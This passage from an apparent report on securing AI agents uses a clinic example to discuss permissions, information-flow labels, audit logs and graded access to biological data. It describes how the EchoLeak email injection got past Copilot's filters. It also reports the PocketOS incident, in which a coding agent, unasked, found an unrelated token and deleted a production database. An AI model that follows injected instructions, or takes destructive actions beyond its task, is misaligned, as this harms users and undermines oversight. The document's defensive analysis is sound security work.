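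The filtered models could also use knowledge that someone gave them. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models did well on 1,000 new questions. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no protection they tested withstood further training combined with supplied documents. This is less dangerous than it sounds, because a person who has the right document can read it without a model.

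O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could make use of this weakness by leaving hazardous knowledge out of the weights, keeping it in a separate database, and letting the model consult the database only when working for trusted users. The developer could then withdraw one person's access without changing the model for anyone else. The clinic's arrangement for its restricted letters works the same way on a smaller scale.

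The results come from fairly small models that the researchers did not train to be competitive. The tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a dangerous project. Filtering also seems to work better for some purposes than others. It did not reliably stop models from producing toxic text, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because offensive text requires no precise knowledge.

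### Tiers for biological data

Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences rather than ordinary text. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, they cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. The developers of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, excluded viral data from training, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that this made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. But when some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on some of the excluded viral sequences, it predicted other excluded sequences better. Anyone who can obtain the missing data can therefore restore at least some of the ability.

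Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that governments should control the data as well as the models. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions, while the highest covers data on changes that make potentially pandemic viruses more dangerous. The controls build up from one level to the next:

| Level | Main condition of access | Examples of added controls |
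|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Managed access | Access logs, download limits |
| 2 | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| 3 | Approval of the particular use | Work inside a trusted research environment |
| 4 | Screening in advance | Stricter identity checks and records of origin |

The environments for the most hazardous data would also bar researchers from exporting the weights of models trained there. Without this ban, a researcher barred from removing the data could still remove a model trained on them. Bhatt and colleagues' rule for company documents follows the same logic, that a model inherits the restrictions on its training data.

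The proposal covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. It also relies on Bloomfield and colleagues' untested assumption that measurements of what a virus does are more hazardous as training data than its genetic sequence alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If larger models can infer a virus's other properties from its sequence too, restricting the measurements would achieve less, and the levels would need revision.

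Access controls could considerably hinder legitimate science. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already uses committees to screen requests for human genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that decisions can take months and are hard or impossible to appeal. They want an independent board to write clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would bind private companies too, whereas many earlier safety rules applied only to institutions with government grants. They would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen during a major outbreak, when many researchers need it quickly. Public funding would pay for secure environments with enough computing power to train models, because small laboratories could not build such environments themselves.

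*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biological questions a language model refuses, applies graded access to the model's answers. It recommends that developers remove one tier of content from pre-training and have models refuse it to nearly everyone. A second tier would be open to verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work, and harmless material would be open to all. The second tier depends on verifying users. Other fields have systems that do this through users' institutions, but according to *BioTIER* nobody has systematically deployed one for AI biosecurity. A developer that wanted to open the second tier today would have to decide for itself whose credentials to accept.

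## Permissions: what an agent may do with what it can read

The clinic's agent broke no access rule when it emailed the neurologist. It had permission to read the patient's record, which it needs to arrange a referral, and to send email. Those permissions would also have let it send the same two sentences to the patient's employer. An access list, even one that filters every search by the user's permissions, has no further effect once the text is in the agent's context. So the fifth assumption, about who reads an item, fails even when every read permission is correct.

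### Twelve possible flows

Say the agent can read three private sources: the patient records, the staff rota and the clinic's mailbox. It can send information out through four channels: email, text messages, a hospital's booking form and an insurer's claims site. Anything from any source can leave through any channel, which gives

3 × 4 = 12

possible flows. The clinic wants some of them, such as a diagnosis in a referral email. Others would be a breach, such as a diagnosis in a text message to the taxi firm that drives patients home. A rule attached to the patient records settles only whether the agent may read them. It does not judge any of the four flows that start there.

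Adding a separate permission for each channel helps less than it seems to. If the clinic lets the agent read patient records so that it can email referrals, and lets it send text messages so that it can tell a nurse about a changed shift, it has also allowed a text message with a diagnosis in it. Twelve flows that the clinic can each allow or forbid make 2¹² = 4,096 possible policies. Switching whole sources and whole channels on or off can express only

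(2³ − 1) × (2⁴ − 1) + 1 = 106

of them, where the final 1 is the policy that blocks everything.

Twelve is also too low, because the agent can combine sources, or save a fact to its memory and send it weeks later, and because an email to the neurologist and an email to a stranger use the same channel.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Security engineers have known a version of this problem since at least 1988, when the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing file. Customers could choose which file received the compiler's debugging output, and one of them chose the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so the system let the compiler overwrite it. Hardy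 called the compiler a confused deputy because it used authority from one party to carry out another's instructions.

Agents bring the problem back. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who asks for a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. A credential, such as a password or token, is a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove that it has permission. Agents usually work with delegated authority, meaning that a person or organisation has lent them its credentials. The service receiving the request can check that a token is valid, but not whether the user wanted this particular action.

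An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which places instructions in text a model will read. In the indirect form, the attacker never uses the agent and plants the instructions in an email, a web page or a document. The model may mistake this data for instructions, and then leak the user's information or act with the user's credentials (Microsoft, 2025). For example, a stranger could email the clinic a message that asks the agent for a list of tomorrow's patients, which the agent is allowed to see but the stranger is not.

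Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which a stranger's text gets the agent to act with the user's authority. The agent may read the clinic's private mailbox, but anyone in the world can write to it. In practice, training a model to recognise hostile text makes attacks succeed less often, while a check on the action can block it whatever led the model to request it.

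### PocketOS: a token that could do too much

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live production database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, gives the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single delete request to Railway, which hosted the database.

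The token was PocketOS's own. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. It covered the whole account, and Crane's post complains that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, points out that Railway also had tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, because it would have limited where the token worked but not which operations it allowed there.

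The backups disappeared along with the database. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and calendars. Railway later recovered the data, as both companies confirm (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). According to Abdelwahab, the delete request had only made the backups look unavailable.

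Authentication worked as designed, since Railway received a valid token and carried out the request. PocketOS lacked a limit on the operations a domain token could perform, a confirmation step, and a way to undo the deletion. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through its API took effect immediately. A week later, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for API deletions.

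PocketOS did have a written rule. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them, and wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model composed it afterwards. The rule also named commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it did not strictly cover a request to Railway. But better wording would hardly have mattered, since nothing outside the model enforced the rule.

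### EchoLeak: a hostile email

The PocketOS deletion involved no outsider, but an outsider could use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to extract confidential data by sending one email. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Aim Security, a start-up, found the flaw in January 2025 and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker's email contained instructions that read like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material and followed the instructions. It put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker when it displayed the answer, without the employee having to click on anything.

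Researchers demonstrated this attack. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives it a critical severity score of 9.3 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it. The repair was slow. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and then found further problems in May, according to Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, quoted in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

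As designed, Copilot could read the emails and files that the employee could open. Microsoft had also installed a filter for hostile instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved web addresses, but the attack got past all three. No rule prevented an answer that drew on both a stranger's email and internal files from triggering an outgoing request. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a list of its outward channels might well have omitted the one that the attack used.

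### The Copilot fault: a label that the software skipped

A later code error allowed Copilot Chat to expose confidential information, with no attacker and no unwanted action involved. Companies can label an email "Confidential" and set a rule that Copilot must not process anything with that label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the rule working on a test message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the content.

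On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot ignored the label on messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed a code error and said in a 10 February update that it was rolling out a fix.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls this true but beside the point, because the companies had not authorised the AI to process the messages. Both are right, since they are talking about different permissions. The controls on what employees could read worked as designed. A separate setting controlled what the assistant could process, and the companies had set it correctly, but the software did not apply it in two folders. This may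 have caused little harm, but an employee could have pasted Copilot's summary of a confidential draft into a document for other people.

### Separate rights for separate acts

Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's authority into four sets: the data it may access, the inferences it may make, the tools it may call and the actions it may take. Access control covers only the first. They call control of the other three action control, and apply it when the agent acts. It is useful to list remembering and sharing separately as well, because an agent may need a fact for one task without needing to keep it or pass it on. For an agent that only moves appointments, the clinic could write:

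| Right | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the record of the patient whose appointment it is moving | Open other patients' records |
| Infer | Estimate how long the appointment will take | Guess at a diagnosis |
| Remember | Save a preference for morning calls | Save a diagnosis |
| Share | Send the patient the new date | Send anything from the record to anyone else |
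| Call tools | Use the calendar and text messages | Use the payment system |
| Execute | Move one appointment | Cancel a doctor's whole day |

Ordinary software outside the model can enforce most of these rows by checking each tool call before running it. The second row is an exception because an inference happens inside the model, where there is no tool call to check. The clinic can only stop the agent from saving or sending the result.

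Surapani and colleagues argue for checking every call in this way instead of trusting an agent once, when it starts. The check should also consider the task. When a receptionist asks for one appointment to be moved, the clinic's software could issue a token that works only for that patient and the calendar, and that expires after ten minutes. The agent's authority is then

what the task needs ∩ what the receptionist may do ∩ what the clinic allows its agents.

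The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second should get the same authority or less.

Railway's newer connection for agents follows some of this. According to Abdelwahab, its tokens are short-lived and the user picks which projects they cover. Abdelwahab also says that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can call a permitted tool for a bad reason.

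Checking each call separately can miss harm that builds up over many calls. An agent that may open the record of anyone with an appointment could open 300 records in an afternoon, each time with permission. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps.

### Asking a person first

The clinic can require a person's approval for irreversible steps, as the Spanish guidance suggests. Crane wants that approval to require something the agent cannot complete itself, such as a text message to the owner. An agent could get past a safeguard that only required typing "DELETE" into a box.

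Approval takes up people's attention. If an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, someone at the clinic spends 100 minutes approving them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn that such prompts can cause fatigue and that attackers can persuade people to approve them. Jenkins and colleagues add that an agent may act faster than a person can review, and that a confident explanation from it encourages the reviewer to agree. They argue that real oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A receptionist who sees only "Send referral? Yes/No" lacks enough information. The clinic would do better to require approval only for messages that leave the building, and to show the reviewer the full text and the address. At 30 seconds each, ten such messages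 a day would take five minutes to approve.

When an action is reversible, a delay can work better than asking for approval. With a 48-hour undo window, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion even if no one had been watching the agent. An undo window doesn't help once a stranger has read a diagnosis, but the clinic could hold outgoing emails for an hour.

### Labels that follow the data

A reviewer or program could judge an email more easily by knowing where its contents came from. Information-flow control labels data and carries the labels along as software uses it. *SPA* (2026) describes two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels record how sensitive information is, so that software can keep it from people who aren't allowed to have it. Integrity labels record how trustworthy information is, so that a stranger's text cannot steer an action that requires trusted input.

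FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies both kinds to agents. It labels everything that enters the model's context and gives the context as a whole the strictest combination. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read a document. With several documents in the context, only someone who may read all of them may receive the output:

R(context) = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

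Suppose the doctor, the patient and the neurologist may read a referral letter, while the doctor and the receptionist may read the staff rota. Once the agent has read both, only the doctor may receive its output. The software would block an email to the neurologist, even if the email did not mention the rota.

Integrity works similarly. One untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted, and the software then refuses consequential calls, such as sending an email to an outside address, whether or not the model recognises an attack. This could have stopped EchoLeak too, if the policy had treated the automatic request as an outgoing channel.

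On its own, this rule would make an agent unusable in a clinic that gets emails from strangers all day. FIDES therefore hides some data from the planning model. The software stores the stranger's email under a name such as "email 7", and the model can file or forward it by name without reading it. If the model needs something from the email, a second model with no tools reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as a date. A date can't contain an instruction to send out the patient list, but it can be false, so a hostile sender might still get an appointment moved to the wrong day.

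CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, fixes the plan before any outside text arrives. One model turns the user's request into a short program. A second model, which has no tools, picks out values such as names and dates from the outside text. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks that source against the policy before each tool call. A stranger's email can therefore change the values the program uses, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

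An agent cannot fully plan some tasks in advance. Costa and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list. The agent has to read the list to determine which tools it needs, and a stranger who can add items to the list can influence what the agent does.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes everyday agent tasks with planted attacks. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies, but practical attacks succeeded against every design, including FIDES, when policy checks were off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a model trained to reason at length. Those two figures show that hiding data helps an agent work under strict rules, but they don't measure how much work the rules prevent. With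 the checks off, the extra machinery in FIDES lowered task completion by 6.3%.

The July 2026 evaluation in *APPA* (2026) gives a better idea of the total loss of usefulness. None of 720 attacks succeeded against its system, which scored between 64.2% and 76.7% for usefulness across three models. In control runs, unprotected agents scored 90.0% to 92.5%, but 30.0% to 39.5% of the attacks on them succeeded. The protection thus reduced usefulness by somewhere between 13 and 28 percentage points. Usefulness also depended heavily on what happened after a refusal. On a second benchmark, removing the plans that help a blocked agent find a permitted alternative cut usefulness to 35.0%.

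With no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% (3/720), the usual 95% upper limit if the attempts were independent. That limit may not hold for a determined attacker, who would not choose attacks at random.

Part of the lost usefulness comes from how labels spread. The rules for combining labels only add restrictions, so an agent that has read one confidential record treats everything afterwards as confidential. Researchers call this label creep. If an agent makes 20 tool calls and one of them, at a random position, brings in sensitive data, then an average of 10.5 calls, or about half, carry the restriction, including the call that brought in the data.

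Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated the effect in groups of agents that pass information to one another. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the share of restricted calls, because an agent that never receives sensitive data keeps its unrestricted label. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents helped too. Groups in which most agents could communicate directly did better than groups that routed messages through intermediaries, since each intermediary also picks up the label. But direct links are more work to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, n agents have

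n(n − 1) / 2

connections, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

Labels still spread in the simulation's ideal arrangement, where agents were connected only if the task required it. The simulation used no language model and counted restricted calls whether or not a policy would have blocked them, so it probably overstates the lost work. The clinic could apply the finding with little effort by giving referrals to one agent and messages about parking to another.

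Otherwise someone has to declassify, which means deciding that a piece of text no longer needs its label. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives this job to a separate model, which sees only the protected records and the proposed output, and releases the output only if it is unrelated to them. The paper reports very low leakage but acknowledges that the checker can make mistakes. This rule would work for a message about parking, but it would block every referral, because a referral is supposed to contain the diagnosis. For referrals, the clinic needs either a doctor to approve the email or a rule that names the recipient.

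More precise tracking might reduce the need for declassification, but *GIF* (2026) explains that this is hard in a language model because any token may slightly affect any later one. Requiring no flow at all is therefore either far too strict or too computationally demanding. *GIF* instead measures how much information about an input an observer could get from the output, and intervenes only when the amount exceeds a limit. The clinic would have to set that limit very low, because the word "epilepsy" contains little information.

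Developers no longer have to build such a system themselves. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) that FIDES was available in its toolkit for building agents. The company still advises developers to expect some injections to succeed and to combine several kinds of defence.

### How much of this is ordinary least privilege

A security engineer might object that all of this is least privilege, the decades-old principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that none of the individual principles they apply is new. Information-flow labels, too, date back to 1970s research on military computers.

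The objection explains the PocketOS incident almost completely. A token that could only change web domains could not have deleted a database, whether an agent, a script or an engineer was using it. The Copilot fault was a bug in an ordinary rule, and Office365ITPros remarks that checking the Sent Items folder looks like an easy pre-release test.

EchoLeak is a less clear case. Blocking unexpected outgoing requests is normal practice and would have stopped this attack. But Copilot's job was to answer questions using internal files and a mailbox that strangers can write to, so Microsoft could not have removed its access to either without making the product much less useful.

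The referral shows most clearly where the objection falls short. An agent that arranges referrals needs to read diagnoses and send email, and those two permissions alone let it email a diagnosis to anyone. The clinic could define a much narrower privilege: to send this patient's diagnosis to this neurologist once this week. That is in the spirit of least privilege, but it governs a flow of information, which an access list cannot express. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore recommends adding information-flow labels on top of least privilege, though it notes that deciding which parts of a model's context should have their own labels remains an unsolved problem.

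Least privilege also requires someone to know in advance what the job needs, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. Halfway through a referral, it may learn that the neurologist wants to see an old brain scan. Either the clinic has already given the agent access to scans, which most referrals do not need, or the agent must stop and ask. Stopping causes little disruption at a clinic that makes a few referrals a day. A company whose agents handle thousands of requests an hour will be tempted to grant the wider permission in advance, which PocketOS did without knowing it.

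## Audit logs: reconstructing what an agent did and why

Suppose the epilepsy patient learns that the clinic emailed part of the medical record to another hospital, and asks how it happened. Tighter permissions can prevent similar emails, but to explain the one the agent already sent, the clinic needs a record of what the agent did.

### Two records of one email

The clinic's database logs every reading of a patient's file. For the referral, the log contains one line:

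| User | Record | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| referral-agent | Patient 4417 | Read | 14 May, 10:42:07 |

A line like this was enough for the patient who suspected a neighbour at the hospital, because that complaint was about someone reading the file. Here the agent was entitled to read the file, and the complaint is about what it did next, which the database has no column to record.

To explain the email, the clinic would need something closer to this:

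| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | At 10:41 a doctor typed: "Refer patient 4417 to neurology for a medication review" |
| Delegated authority | The doctor's, through a token for this patient's record and outgoing email that expired at 10:51 |
| Context | The clinic's standing instructions (version 12), the patient's record as it stood at 10:42, a memory note from March, and the hospital's contact page |
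| Tool call | Send an email to the neurologist, with the address and full text, including two sentences from the record |
| Checks | The address was on the clinic's approved list. Nobody approved the text |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message at 10:43:10 |
| Effect | The neurologist's office replied two days later, and the agent filed the reply under patient 4417 |

The log needs separate rows for the result and the effect. The agent's software receives immediate confirmation that the mail server accepted the message, but the effect happens at another hospital, and the clinic may find out about it late or never.

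Few logs contain all of this. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods by whether they record five kinds of information: the agents' state, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, any reasoning the model wrote out, and permissions. They warn that even a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence. The clinic could log every word of the email and still be unable to show whose authority the agent was using.

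The two records would let the clinic settle different questions:

| Question | Using the access log | Using the fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Who opened the patient's record? | The agent's account | The agent's account, on a doctor's instruction |
| Did anything from the record leave the clinic? | No way to tell | Yes, two sentences |
| Did the agent have permission to send it? | No way to tell | Yes, for this patient and for email |
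| Did a person approve the text? | No way to tell | No |
| Why did the agent quote those two sentences? | No way to tell | The clinic can list the possible sources, but not the cause |
| Did the hospital pass them on? | No way to tell | No way to tell |

### Tracing the email to its inputs

The fuller record lists what the model received, but not which parts of it influenced its actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a typical trace lists the steps an agent took but omits what each step relied on, so an investigator has to infer it.

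If the clinic saved the whole context, it can test possible reasons the agent quoted the diagnosis, such as the memory note from March. It loads the same version of the model, supplies the same context, and replaces the email tool with a dummy that sends nothing. It then runs the task 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the agent quotes the diagnosis in 45 runs with the note and 10 without, the note made a difference. One run of each would prove little, because the model's output varies by chance.

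The test can miss a real cause. The diagnosis appears in both the note and the patient's record, so removing only one may not change how often the agent quotes it. The clinic would have to remove both. If the agent keeps adding unnecessary medical detail whatever the clinic removes, the behavior may come from its training, which is much harder to trace. The clinic also can't run the test once the supplier withdraws that version of the model.

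Saving contexts need not take much space. The model receives its whole context again at every step, so if each of n steps adds k tokens, saving every context in full takes

k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens, while saving only the additions takes k × n. For 20 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that is 210,000 tokens against 20,000. Software can rebuild any context from the additions, as long as it also logged whatever it cut or summarised to save room.

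Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the clinic could log that too. For example, a model might write, "The neurologist will need the seizure history, so I will quote it." That reason is plausible, but it may not be what caused the model to quote the history. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The clinic should therefore record the reasoning only as text the model wrote, and use it to decide which inputs to test first. An explanation requested afterwards, like the one PocketOS's founder asked for, is even weaker evidence of why the model acted.

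### Five properties of an auditable agent

Nian and colleagues ask what an investigator would need in order to reach a defensible verdict about an agent. Their example is close to the clinic's: an agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed too much. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ),

where s is the action, c is the circumstances, ν is whether the action complied with a stated rule, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the protection against someone altering the record. Each part depends on a different property of the system.

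Action recoverability means an investigator can reconstruct each relevant action. Nian and colleagues separately measure coverage, the share of actions the log includes, and fidelity, how much of each action it preserves. If the agent made ten tool calls and the log lists nine, coverage is 90%. If each entry should have eight fields and has four, fidelity is 50%. A log that lists every email without its text has 100% coverage but would not help the patient.

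Lifecycle coverage concerns what happened around the action, such as retries, refusals and approvals. Suppose the agent first tried to attach the patient's entire record, the clinic's software blocked it, and the agent tried again with two sentences. Someone who saw only the second attempt would take it for a routine referral. Gaps are also ambiguous, since a missing approval could mean that nobody approved the email or that nobody logged the approval. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open but suggest that software could mark the start and end of every phase.

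Policy checkability means that a program can determine from the log whether the agent followed a rule. The program can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log is not enough to decide. If a clinic requires a person's approval for every email containing health data, but the log entries have no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it records. Policy checkability covers only rules that a program can apply mechanically, which excludes vague rules such as a ban on disclosing anything that might identify a patient.

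Responsibility attribution requires a record of the whole chain, from the person who made the request, through any agents that passed it on, to the tool that carried it out. Evidence integrity requires protecting the log from later changes, and the other four properties are of little use without that protection.

### What the three tests found

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools that some of them had built.

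A program scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. It reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical, although only 134 of the total were in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted whatever the model sent it without checking. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That may be right, but the scan did not examine any logs, and a project with an unsafe email tool can still keep a perfect record of the emails it sent.

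The second set is stronger evidence. Aegis, a program that sits between a model and its tools, checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It writes a protected record in every case. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of the delays were under 23.1 milliseconds, whereas a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, an agent that made 200 calls a day would lose less than two seconds, so speed is a poor reason not to keep records.

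Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but 48 is too few to establish how well it would do against a determined attacker. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, 200 harmless calls a day would mean two or three interruptions. Its records identified the program that made each call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

The third set concerns missing logs. The researchers slightly adjusted each agent's word choices as it wrote, so that someone with the right key could later tell which agent wrote which part of a joint text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. In a harsher test, with every agent identifier removed, it scored 21.5–24.5%, against 0–4.2% for other methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17–25% of the time, so this result means little unless the measure is stricter than a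 simple count of correct names, though Nian and colleagues call it non-trivial. The method would not help the clinic much, because it identifies which agent wrote a text, not which tools an agent used.

The researchers did not carry out a complete audit of any working system or test commercial agents. Their results show that keeping good records is practical, but they don't show that anyone does it.

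### Who can use the records

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They looked for clear descriptions of several functions:

| Function | Documents that described it clearly |
|---|---|
| Traces or monitoring of what the agent did | 37 |
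| A pause for checking before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge an action and get a review | 1 |

The only document in the last row was about AI in general and did not describe an agent. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that traces mostly help developers reproduce failures and evaluators score tasks, and are much less useful to the people an agent's actions affect.

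The counts do not measure how many real agents lack a complaints procedure. One person did most of the classifying, the sample favoured documents with plenty of technical detail, and a company may have controls that it does not publish. Papers about how well an agent writes code are also unlikely to cover complaints. But the conclusion has some independent support. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) reviews earlier work on traces, finds that it concentrates on debugging, evaluation and failure diagnosis, and reports no earlier framework for explaining an agent's decisions to its users. It also cites a 2025 finding by Deshpande and colleagues that leading models were unreliable at finding failures in traces, though newer models may do better.

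The patient is in a worse position than a user because the doctor gave the agent its instruction, and the patient may not know that an agent was involved. Giving the patient the full record would not help much. It contains token details and version numbers, and similar records may contain data about other patients.

Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each audience its own view of the same record, with a shared identifier for the action. The clinic's engineers could see every tool call. The patient could get a short letter stating that on 14 May the clinic's software emailed two sentences about the diagnosis to a named neurologist at the doctor's request. The letter would include a reference number and the name of someone who can correct a mistake. If the patient disputes the letter, the clinic can use the number to find the original entry.

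### Who is responsible for the email

The fuller record shows that the agent sent the email and that a doctor had asked for a referral, but not who is to blame if the email was wrong.

Part of the difficulty is technical. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers in an agent's work: the person who makes a request, the organisation that set up the agent, the main agent, any agents it passes work to, and the tools. They recommend tracking who delegated authority to whom separately from where the content came from. In the referral, authority passed from the doctor to the agent under the clinic's rules, and the two sentences came from the patient's record. If a stranger's message in the clinic's mailbox had prompted the agent to add those sentences, the record of authority would look the same, and the clinic would discover the stranger's part only by tracing the content.

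Even with a log that covered both, someone would have to judge how to divide the blame. The doctor asked for a referral but did not choose the wording. The clinic decided not to require approval, and the supplier may have designed the agent to quote from records by default. How much blame each deserves depends on their duties under contracts, professional rules and the law. After the PocketOS deletion, both companies agreed that the agent had sent a valid delete request, but they disagreed about how far Railway's tokens were at fault.

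Shi and DiFranzo follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in treating accountability as a procedure in which someone must answer to a body that can ask questions, pass judgement and require a remedy. A log can be evidence in that procedure, but the clinic also has to decide who will hear the patient's complaint and what that person has the power to change.

### Logs that an agent can change

Agents sometimes have permission to change files on the machine that stores their logs. An agent might delete old entries to free up disk space, or follow a hostile instruction to remove the traces of an attack. An investigator can't put much trust in a log that the agent could have edited.

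Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the first, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the software lets users only add entries. At the third, a hash chain links the entries together, and at the fourth, the software also signs them.

A hash function turns any text into a short code. Even a small change to the text produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code as the first. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the one before:

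hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i and hᵢ its code, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two texts end to end. Say entry 1 covers reading the record, entry 2 the email and entry 3 the neurologist's reply. If someone removes the two quoted sentences from entry 2, an auditor who recalculates the codes will get an h₂ that differs from the stored one and will know that somebody changed the entry.

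An intruder who controls the whole log can get around this by changing entry 2 and recalculating h₂ and h₃, which makes the chain consistent again. Cutting off the last few entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain. The usual defence is to send the latest code at regular intervals to someone outside the intruder's reach. If the clinic sends it every hour and its agent makes 200 tool calls in an eight-hour day, an intruder can alter at most about 25 entries before the next code goes out. Any change to older entries would conflict with a code the clinic has already sent.

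Digital signatures offer another defence. The logging software signs entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. This works only if the agent cannot access the secret key, since otherwise it could sign false entries.

None of these methods ensures that entries are accurate or that every action is logged. If a software fault records that a doctor approved the email when nobody did, the chain will preserve the false entry. If the agent finds a way to send email without going through the logging software, the log will have no entry for that email and no gap to show that one is missing.

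Keeping a second record elsewhere helps reveal missing entries. Wang and colleagues distinguish logging inside the agent's own software from logging at the boundary, where its requests reach another system. The clinic's mail server logs every message that passes through it, even if the agent's software does not. If the agent has no permission to change the server's log, the clinic can compare it with the agent's log and investigate any email that appears only on the server.

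### What the law requires organisations to log

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk systems in three articles. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. *Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep those logs for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both retention duties cover only logs the organisation controls, and other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

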